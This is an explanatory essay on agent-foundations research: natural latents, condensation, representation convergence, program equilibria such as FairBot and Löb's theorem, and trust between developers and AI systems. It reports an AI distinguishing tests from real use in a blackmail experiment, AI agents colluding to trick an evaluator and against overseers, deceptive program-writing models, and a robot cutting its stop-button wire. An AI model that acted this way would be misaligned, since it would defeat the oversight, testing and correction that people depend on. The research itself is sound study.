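The theorem guarantees almost nothing when each batch is a single flip, but with ten flips in each batch, every robot that fully explains the connection between the two batches must have a variable that almost determines the type of coin, whatever else it tracks.

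Wentworth and Lorell work through a harder case, in which the coin can have any bias between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Someone flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same again. The two batches will nearly always have the same majority unless the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, and there is about a 6 per cent chance that it is. Someone who has seen one batch has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other. By the theorem, someone who knows the bias must have on average at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

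The majority is not a natural latent, because knowing that both batches had more heads than tails doesn't make them independent. Seeing 900 heads in the first is still a reason to expect about 900 in the second. Once we know the coin's bias, the batches are independent, and each one gives a good estimate of that bias. Wentworth and Lorell therefore expect the bias of a die to be approximately a natural latent between the first 500 rolls and the next 500. They recommend grouping the rolls into large batches because their bound on the error gets worse as the number of parts grows.

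#### What the theorem requires

The theorem requires both reasoners to make the same predictions, a condition that is hard to meet when one is much more capable. An AI that forecasts the weather better than any person doesn't share people's predictions about it, so the theorem applies only to observations that both predict equally well. The two reasoners must also agree on some way of dividing the world into parts.

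Even then, a natural latent may not exist. It exists exactly when each part alone reveals some shared fact and the parts are independent given that fact, which is a strong requirement. For example, the accounts of two unreliable witnesses to the same accident share information about what happened, but neither is enough to establish what happened.

The theorem also puts no limit on how hard the translation can be. If the robot's hidden variable is the raw record of X₁, computing the supervisor's concept from it means working the concept out from scratch. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that two reasoners who want to communicate still have to discover which words refer to which variables.

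### Condensation

In 2025, Sam Eisenstat published condensation, a second theory with a similar aim. It covers many concepts at once, and each may concern different parts of the data. In *Condensation and relevance*, Demski explains the name by comparing it with compression. Compression squeezes all the information together, whereas condensation sorts it into separate droplets, so an ordinary question requires looking at only a few.

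Kirchner's *Elementary condensation* (2026) gives a small example. A coin toss picks the topic of a three-word message, animals or tools. Each word is then equally likely to be "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, or "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. The message contains 4 bits, one for the topic and one for the choice of each word. Someone files this information in drawers, each labelled with the words it concerns. Anyone who asks about some of the words has to read every drawer whose label mentions any of them. The drawers that mention a word must together be enough to reconstruct it.

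| How the topic is filed | Bits read to learn words 1 and 2 |
|---|---|
| Separately with each word | 4 |
| Once, under all three words | 3 |
| Under words 2 and 3, and again with word 1 | 4 |

The first two words together contain only 3 bits, so the second filing system is the only one without waste. Eisenstat proves that if two filing systems both score well enough on all such questions, they will contain roughly the same concepts in roughly the same places. More exactly, what matches is everything filed under a given set of words or any larger set that includes it. The topic in this example is also a natural latent, because any one word reveals it and the words are independent once we know it. But condensation can also handle a message with another concept that concerns only two of the words.

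Kirchner tried the score on features extracted from small language models, including GPT-2. The score ranked extraction methods in a mostly sensible order, but Kirchner points out that this didn't test the theorem. One could test it by extracting concepts twice from different random starting points and checking whether the results match.

#### Degrees of objectivity

In July 2026, Eisenstat's *Research directions in condensation* set out how closely two sets of concepts must match under different assumptions. He starts from a condition called almost perfect condensation. Roughly, it requires a limited number of hidden variables that account for how the observations depend on one another. Each variable must also be recoverable from a large enough sample of the observations it affects. For example, the hidden variables could be the biases of many dice, and each observation could be the sum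 of a roll of two of them. A die's bias can be worked out from enough of these sums, though not from a single one.

If the hidden variables in both sets also affect clearly different groups of observations, they should match one to one. If this is true of only one set, each of its variables should match a group of variables in the other. If this is true of neither set, each variable in one is still determined by a small number of variables in the other.

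This last kind of match, few-to-one, may be common. Suppose two analysts summarise a share price that goes up or down by a penny every day. One notes the price in the middle of the year, then in the middle of each half, and so on. The other does the same but starts from a different date. The two summaries may have no numbers in common, but a few nearby numbers from one are enough to estimate any number in the other fairly well. A person's concepts and an AI's could be related in this way. If so, someone who looked inside the AI for a single variable that means "injury" would not find one, even though a few variables together contained the concept.

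Eisenstat calls his examples rather artificial and asks for better ones. Ordinary scenes are difficult because their concepts overlap. The position of a tree and the shape of one of its branches affect many of the same points in a picture, and one can't always infer the tree's position without looking at the branch. Until someone handles such cases, condensation is more useful for stating what agreement between minds could mean than as evidence that minds do agree.

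### Whether neural networks converge

A network turns each picture or sentence into a long list of numbers, called its representation or embedding. Researchers can check whether separately trained networks end up alike by comparing which lists are close together in each network. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and three colleagues proposed that networks become more alike as they improve, even if one learns from pictures and another from text, because they are all approaching the same model of reality. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

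Their main test used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each pair, they found the ten nearest pictures according to a vision model and the ten nearest captions according to a language model. The score is the average share of the ten pictures whose own captions were among the ten captions. Better language models scored higher.

Three papers from 2026 give conflicting interpretations of this result. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) points out that some similarity scores rise with the size of the networks even when the networks have nothing in common. Longer lists of numbers can resemble each other by chance, and researchers who report the best match between any two layers have more pairs to choose from when the networks are deeper. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions to see what scores chance alone would produce, and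 counted only the excess. For one common measure of overall similarity, the correlation between the score and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For a measure based on shared neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks become more alike in which things they place close together, but not in the distances between them.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) finds that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. For each model, the researchers linked all 1,024 items into a single network with the shortest possible total length, then counted the links that two models had in common. After the same correction for chance, all 204 pairs of vision and language models agreed significantly. But when the researchers also required the lengths of the shared links to match fairly closely, less than 6 per cent of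 the agreement remained.

The third paper, *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026), casts more doubt on the hypothesis. It argues that 1,024 pictures are too few. If only one other picture in the collection shows a car, both models will probably choose it as the nearest neighbour of a picture of a car, however differently they represent cars. With more pictures to choose from, a vision model may find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make. When Koepke and colleagues increased the collection to 15 million, the share of common neighbours among the nearest ten fell from 13.5 to 0.8 per cent. Having more choice doesn't fully explain the drop, because pairs of language models or pairs of vision models still shared between 35 and 62 per cent in the larger collections.

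When Koepke and colleagues increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the size of the collection, the agreement between pictures and text held steady. Vision and language models therefore seem to share broad categories, but they arrange things differently within each category. Longer captions only partly reduced this difference, and going beyond 100 to 250 words helped little. These results also weaken the other two papers' case for close agreement, since both used the original 1,024 pairs, where the ten nearest neighbours are already about a hundredth of the collection.

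Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the trend had continued in newer language models. It had partly continued when they measured ability by how well a model predicts text. When they measured ability by tests of reasoning and knowledge, the newer models were no more like the vision model than the strongest models in the original trend were. This counts against the view that the two kinds of model will become completely alike as they become more capable.

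#### Translating without a dictionary

The best evidence of shared structure comes from models that all learned from text. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a program to translate one model's embeddings into another's. It learned from a million embeddings from each model, with no passages in common. Its translations had to look like real embeddings, preserve the relationships between passages, and return the original embeddings when translated back.

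Jha and colleagues then gave the translator an embedding and checked whether its output was closest to the right one among 8,192 candidates. In 14 of the 20 directions they tested, 82 to 100 per cent of translated embeddings matched, while untranslated ones essentially never did. This would hardly be possible if the two models organised meaning in unrelated ways.

The method was trained on search questions and Wikipedia passages. It also did well on most tests with tweets, but on medical records its success ranged from 1 to 100 per cent, depending on the pair of models. Most safety questions about concepts concern unfamiliar situations, so the poor results on medical records matter more than the near-perfect ones on Wikipedia.

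#### Alike inside or alike in behaviour

Models can also score high on similarity without shared understanding. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared language models on 800 problems. On one standard measure of overall similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, the models were more alike on problems that most of them failed (0.897) than on those that most of them solved (0.830), although the reverse was true in mathematics. Networks with random weights, which had learned nothing, scored 0.864, while trained ones scored 0.612. The exact numbers deserve caution, because this measure's correlation with ability fell to 0.45 when Gröger and colleagues corrected it for chance. But the results show that researchers can't take a high score on it as evidence of shared concepts.

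Networks with the same accuracy can also differ internally. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026), small networks with different training histories reached the same accuracy in 16 of 20 pairs. Their internal representations still reflected those histories, and they disagreed on about 3 per cent of individual cases. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem requires two networks to make the same predictions, which equal accuracy doesn't establish.

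None of these experiments compares an AI with a person, but *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) comes closer. It makes a separate embedding of each person's brain activity while they look at photographs, then translates between people by rotating one embedding onto another, without knowing which responses belong to the same photograph. This supports the idea that people organise what they see in a shared way, and AI models could be compared against the common space. Such comparisons will need care, because the choice of similarity measure can change which models look most like the brain, according to work cited by Gröger and colleagues.

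### Senses, surroundings and goals

Alfred Harwood of Dovetail argues in *Abstractions are not Natural* that when two systems share a concept, it is almost entirely because they are alike. A robot with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept of blue. Someone who has never come across a laptop won't have a concept of one, and a tarantula can't form the concept of Bulgaria, even if it is exposed to information about the country.

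To show that goals matter too, Harwood describes a game on a board of 36 black or white squares. One player gets points for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. The other gets points for white squares around the edge and black squares in the middle. If both have to use short programs, the first will probably form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "edge" and "middle". If the first player has unlimited memory, it may need no concepts, since it can list what to do for every square. Harwood says that once the hypothesis allows for all these differences, it comes close to the trivial claim that identical systems have identical concepts.

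In a comment on the essay, Wentworth agrees that two systems must live in mostly the same environment to share concepts, but he disagrees with the rest. He points out that people can't see infrared light or radio waves, yet formed concepts of both once they became capable enough to use them. In his view, every environment contains a definite set of natural concepts. A weak agent may use only some of them, but a very capable one will need nearly all, because thinking with them takes much less effort than thinking without them. He says it would clearly refute this view if generally capable systems with different goals failed to converge on the same concepts.

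This reply improves the hypothesis by making it bolder and easier to test. It also partly deals with the board game, because neither player needs general abilities. Harwood doesn't discuss another feature of the game, which is that the squares start with random colours. No square carries information about any other, so there is nothing for a natural latent to explain. "Top half" is a useful concept only because of how someone chose to award the points. The game therefore doesn't refute the theorem, but it shows that an agent can have good concepts that come from its goals and not from the structure of its world. Many human concepts could be like that, and "weed" is an obvious example.

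The evidence from pictures and text partly supports Harwood's point about the senses. Language models closely match one another in the fine detail of their representations, and so do vision models, but the two groups don't match each other. Wentworth could answer that neither kind is capable enough yet. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that some networks trained separately on pictures and on text must reach the same representation, apart from a rotation. But the proof assumes that both kinds of data come from one world and that both training procedures treat the same situations as related, so it shows similar training producing similar concepts, as Harwood would expect.

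### Shared training text

Even where models do agree, their agreement may come from shared training data. Companies train language models on much of the same internet text, and people wrote nearly all of it using human concepts. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) concedes that nobody can train large models on completely independent data, but gives three reasons to think the overlap doesn't explain everything. Vision and language models resemble each other although one learns from pixels and the other from words. Models trained on very different collections of pictures also resemble each other. And untrained networks show almost no similarity on the paper's measure, so the design of the networks can't be the cause.

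These are fair points, but the photographs still carry human influence. People took them, usually of things they care about, and often from the angle that shows those things best. A vision model that has learned only from such photographs has had a good deal of help in dividing the world as people do. A better test would use a system that had learned from its own sensors, without human text or photographs.

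For current AI systems, it may not matter much whether their concepts come from the world or from us. If a language model has a concept close to "injury" because it read millions of human sentences about injuries, people can still use that concept to instruct it. But this is a similarity between our concepts and those of particular AI systems, and it could fade if later systems learned mainly from their own experience or from text written by other AI systems. Only the natural abstraction hypothesis would give a reason to expect the similarity to last.

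### Whether values are natural concepts

People most want an AI to share their concepts of good and bad, which may be among the least natural. Suppose a supervisor's instructions on Monday and on Tuesday each show that she wants fragile parcels on the lower shelves. Like the bias of a coin, this preference can be recovered from either day's instructions alone, so a robot that models her well should have a variable for it. But neither day's instructions show what she would want if a fire forced her to choose between the parcels and a stray cat, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the robot's variables contain that preference.

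Words such as "fair" raise a further difficulty because people use them differently. One person's judgements may reveal what she means by the word but not what her neighbour means, so there may be no single concept of fairness to recover. An AI could learn that people disagree and predict each of them correctly, but someone would still have to tell it whose concept to use.

Coarse agreement may also not be enough for a system that searches hard for the best way to follow an instruction, like the robot that hid its mess behind a neat front row. If an AI's concept of injury matches ours in all ordinary cases but differs in the details, a powerful search could find the cases where they differ. Koepke and colleagues found this kind of difference in detail between vision and language models.

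## When one mind can read the other's workings

People can't read each other's minds, so they go by tone of voice, facial expressions and past behaviour, and use contracts and audits when that isn't enough. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) points out that programs can be fully transparent to one another. Some theorems about pairs of agents assume this transparency, so they may hold for two AI systems even though they fail for two humans. A human and an AI fall in between, because only the human can inspect the other's workings.

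### A dilemma for two programs

Suppose two robots from rival delivery firms will share a loading dock once and never meet again. Each can keep the aisle clear (cooperate) or block it with parcels to save itself time (defect).

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot cooperates** | 3 points each | 0 for the robot, 5 for the other |
| **Robot defects** | 5 for the robot, 0 for the other | 1 point each |

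In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns a robot more whatever the other robot does (5 points instead of 3 if the other cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if it defects). Both therefore defect and get 1 point each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Now suppose that each firm submits a program to choose for its robot, and that each program receives the other's source code before it chooses. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs for which neither firm could do better by replacing only its own. For example, a program might cooperate if the other program's code is identical to its own, and defect otherwise. If both firms submit this program, they get 3 points each, and a firm that switches to any other program gets at most 1. But adding a comment to one copy is enough to make the other defect, as Andrew Critch notes in *Parametric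 Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016).

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied FairBot, a program that bases its choice on what the other program will do instead of how its code is written. FairBot searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. If the other program always defects, no such proof exists as long as the proof system proves only true statements, so FairBot also defects and gets 1 point instead of 0.

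### Why two FairBots cooperate

The outcome is harder to see when two FairBots meet, since each needs a proof about the other. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates, and B the statement that the second does.

1. If A is provable, the second FairBot will find the proof and cooperate, so B is true.
2. If B is provable, the first FairBot will find the proof and cooperate, so A is true.
3. If "A and B" is provable, then so are A and B separately, and both are therefore true.
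4. Anyone can prove step 3 by examining the two programs. It has the form "if P is provable, then P", where P is "A and B".
5. By Löb's theorem, P is therefore provable. Both FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

This is the theorem that led an agent to take five dollars instead of ten. Its proof starts from a proof that if P is provable, then P is true, and uses a sentence S equivalent to "if S is provable, then P". Suppose S is provable. Then "if S is provable, then P" is provable too, and so is the fact that S is provable, because one can check the proof. Together these give a proof of P, so by the starting assumption P is true. This argument shows that if S is provable, then P is true, which is what S states. We have therefore proved S, so S is provable and P follows.

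Two FairBots cooperate because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect, though mutual defection may seem just as consistent. Suppose a more trusting program cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, prove that swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout two such programs also swaps their choices. The swap turns FairBot into the trusting program, so two trusting programs defect against each other. The researchers also settle an open problem by proving that the trusting program cooperates with FairBot while FairBot defects. They checked their results in Lean.

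FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although defecting would earn it 5 points instead of 3. Barasz and colleagues see this as a fault. They compare such a program to a cold virus that has "chosen" not to mutate into something worse, and nobody would repay that favour by infecting their friends. Before cooperating, their PrudentBot also requires a proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. It must look for this second proof in a stronger logical system than the first, or it couldn't cooperate with a copy of itself.

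A real program also has to stop searching at some point. Critch proved that two FairBots that consider only proofs up to a certain length still cooperate if the limit is high enough. Levine lists the required limit as an open problem, so the theorem shows that such cooperation is possible, but not how much computation it would take.

### Payor's lemma

James Payor found a result that can replace Löb's theorem in arguments like this. Let x be the statement that everyone in a group cooperates, and let T be the statement "if x is provable, then x". *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* interprets T as the group's trustworthiness, meaning that if the group verifies that it will cooperate, then it will. The lemma, which has a short proof, states that if one can prove "if T is provable, then x", one can prove x.

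1. If x is true, then T is true, because an "if" statement with a true conclusion is true.
2. Anyone with a proof of x can therefore turn it into a proof of T. So if x is provable, T is provable.
3. By assumption, if T is provable, then x. Combined with step 2, this gives "if x is provable, then x", which is T.
4. We have now proved T, so T is provable, and by the assumption x is true.

This proof doesn't need the strange sentence S. To use the lemma, each member of the group can follow the rule "cooperate if I can prove T." If T is provable, they all cooperate, as the lemma assumes. If one member always defects, the others can't prove T, because if they could, then by Löb's theorem they could also prove that everyone cooperates. So they defect too, and the defector can't exploit them.

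Demski hopes that Payor's lemma will also work for uncertain agents. In *Comparing Payor & Löb*, he explains that Löb's theorem effectively lets an agent trust its belief in a statement only if it already believes the statement. Under ordinary uncertainty, by contrast, a forecaster can be confident that her estimate of the chance of rain is accurate while thinking that rain is unlikely. Cooperation based on Löb's theorem can also depend on exactly which axioms each agent uses, as with PrudentBot, even when the agents consider all the axioms very probably sound. Payor's lemma looks easier to extend to probabilities, but Demski hadn't yet found a decision procedure that does so.

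### Running the other program

An agent could also run the other program to see what it does. If both try this, each simulation starts another and neither finishes. Caspar Oesterheld's solution is a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program's response to it and copies the result. If ε is 0.05, a chain of simulations contains 20 programs on average. The last one cooperates and all the others copy it, so both players cooperate.

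This program runs a small risk of being exploited. Against a program that always defects, it cooperates 5 per cent of the time and averages 0.95 points. The defector averages 1.2, much less than the 3 it could have had by cooperating.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer examine which outcomes simulation can sustain in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024). They point out that the method works badly with three or more players, because each program has to simulate at least two others, each simulation starts at least two more, and the total grows exponentially. Payor's lemma can handle a group of any size, but it requires proofs.

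Analysing another program's code has proved difficult in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 prisoner's dilemma tournament in which the submitted programs could read each other's code. Code analysis was so fragile that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. The organisers of a later tournament gave programs a safe way to simulate their opponents instead.

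### Trusting a successor

Löb's theorem helps two FairBots, but it is an obstacle for an agent building a successor. Suppose the warehouse robot acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, and it designs a replacement that follows the same rule with the same axioms. Before switching the replacement on, it tries to prove that whatever the replacement proves safe is safe. It would then have to prove, for example, that "if it is provable that cutting the stop button's wire is safe, then cutting the wire is safe". By Löb's theorem, it could then prove that cutting the wire is safe. The same argument applies to every other action, so a robot that could prove its replacement trustworthy could also prove every action safe. It can avoid the problem by giving its replacement weaker axioms, but then each generation can prove less than the one before.

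Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle. They say a property "tiles" if an agent that has it will want to keep it and pass it on. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines trust without mentioning proofs. One agent trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other when given the chance. The definition applies to an AI and its successor, a person deciding whether to rely on an AI, and an AI that is content to let a person press its stop button.

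Their agents avoid the obstacle by weighing probabilities instead of proving that actions are safe. They follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action that the agent would have wanted to commit to in advance. In the standard example, a perfect predictor tosses a coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for 10 dollars. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent 100 dollars, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Being willing to pay is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = 45 dollars on average. An agent that decides only after seeing heads will refuse to pay, so before the toss it would want to rewrite itself to pay. An updateless agent already pays, so it has no reason to rewrite itself.

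Demski and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, even though it doesn't know exactly what it will do later. One assumption is that each modification changes a single response and always works. Another is that the agent can judge the value of its future choice as accurately as if it already knew the choice. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and admit that this assumption is a serious weakness.

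Even without these assumptions, the theorem would preserve bad goals as well as good ones. A robot with the goal of cutting its wire would leave the warehouse to a successor with the same goal. The proof also uses one set of probabilities and one utility function throughout, so it doesn't yet cover a person and an AI with different beliefs or goals.

The work has continued in small steps. In May 2025, Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* suggested that a program could prove it will have safety proofs in the future, instead of proving directly that it is safe. Payor expects the method to be brittle and says the idea isn't new. According to Demski's *Understanding Trust project update* from January 2026, a second paper drops the special class of self-modifying actions and assumes that any action might disrupt the agent's reasoning. In *Coherent Care*, also from 2026, Demski is still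 trying to choose an achievable next theorem. He wants it to allow for agents whose concepts change, which he considers important for trust between humans and AI systems.

### When only one side can look

A developer can read an AI's weights, copy it and run it again, while the AI sees only what she shows it. Duclaux and colleagues model unequal access by giving each program a belief about the other program instead of its source code. They say a player has "undetectable deviations" if it can always switch to a program that acts differently but looks the same to the other player. They prove that if both players can do this, the only stable outcomes are those of the original game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection.

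Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma, a developer promises to cooperate if she reads the AI's program and finds that it will cooperate. If the AI does cooperate, she gets 3 points for keeping her promise and 5 for breaking it, and the AI can't tell in advance which she will do. An AI that understands this will defect. The cooperation between two FairBots, which can read each other's programs, therefore doesn't carry over to a developer and an AI, however well she can read it.

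One-sided access works better if the developer has her own reasons to keep her word. Suppose breaking a promise would damage her reputation, so she gets 2 points for it instead of 5. She will then cooperate whenever she reads that the AI will cooperate, and the AI gets 3 points for cooperating instead of 1 for defecting. The AI needs good evidence of what she stands to lose, but it doesn't need to read her mind. Published commitments and legal penalties could provide that evidence.

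FairBot's protection against exploitation also survives. A developer who relies on an AI only when she has a valid proof that it will cooperate is safe even if the AI can't see anything about her. But such a proof is hard to get. Levine notes that even the engineers who design an AI often can't follow its thinking except by reading the text it writes while reasoning. A developer who insisted on proof would have to reject nearly every neural network.

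She could accept strong evidence instead. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that assigns probabilities to what the other program might be and cooperates if the total probability of cooperative programs is high enough. Unlike FairBot, this program can be fooled. If the threshold is 90 per cent and tests leave a 5 per cent chance that the AI is a treacherous lookalike, the program will cooperate and be exploited one time in twenty.

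A developer who can copy an AI can simulate its behaviour instead of proving what it will do. If the AI always responds the same way to the same input, one run shows what it will do with that input. If it chooses partly at random, she needs many runs, because an AI that betrays her 1 per cent of the time still has about a 60 per cent chance of behaving well in 50 runs in a row.

Duclaux and colleagues point out that the AI can still behave differently, undetected, on every input outside the tests, so testing deters bad behaviour only if the AI can't tell a test from a real situation. Claude Opus 4 evidently made that distinction in Anthropic's blackmail experiment.

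### When AI systems can read each other

AI systems may come closer to meeting FairBot's conditions with one another than with us. That could be dangerous where safety depends on one AI reporting another. If each would gain by reporting the other, but both would be better off if neither did, they face a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means colluding against their overseers. Duclaux and colleagues found that in simulated populations of programs, greater transparency increased both how much cooperation could be stable and how much evolved. They suggest that designers control what AI systems can learn about one another.

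Actual AI systems may not need proofs to collude. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports on incidents involving OpenAI's agents and the company Hugging Face, in which agents worked together to trick an evaluator. Some ended their own runs to get information for others. The theorems don't apply here, since no agent had proved anything about another's code. Agents that come from the same model may expect each other to behave alike, or training may have taught them to help one another. Limiting access to source code wouldn't prevent either kind of cooperation.

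### Language models that write programs for each other

Language models can already read and write strategies as code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models 239 human-written programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers removed comments and descriptive class names, and 84 per cent when they scrambled all the names in the code.

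They then had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Before writing each new program, a copy could read its opponent's previous one. The researchers told some copies just to maximise their score, others to do so without deception, and others to deceive where it helped. The deceivers didn't do much better than their opponents, and they exploited the honest players only moderately. When the researchers simulated evolution among the three types, honest players and deceivers could each take over the population in the prisoner's dilemma. In a more complicated game about collecting coins, the plain score-maximisers always won.

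The programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first round and much less afterwards. The models mostly studied their opponents between rounds and then wrote programs that reacted to what happened during play. That works because each program played ten rounds of the game, and people can sustain cooperation in repeated games without reading anyone's code. The experiment therefore doesn't test the theorem about two FairBots that meet only once. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* also describes a 2026 benchmark in which models that were better at reasoning defected more readily when they played only once.

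Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's set-up suggests a way around unreadable weights. Kimi K2 is as opaque as any other large network, but anyone can read and test the short programs it wrote. A person and an AI could each hand one decision to a published program, and the theorems would then apply to the two programs even though neither party could read the other's mind. Both would need assurance that the programs control the decision. A robot that has submitted a cooperative program for the loading dock could still block the aisle if nothing forces it to follow the program.
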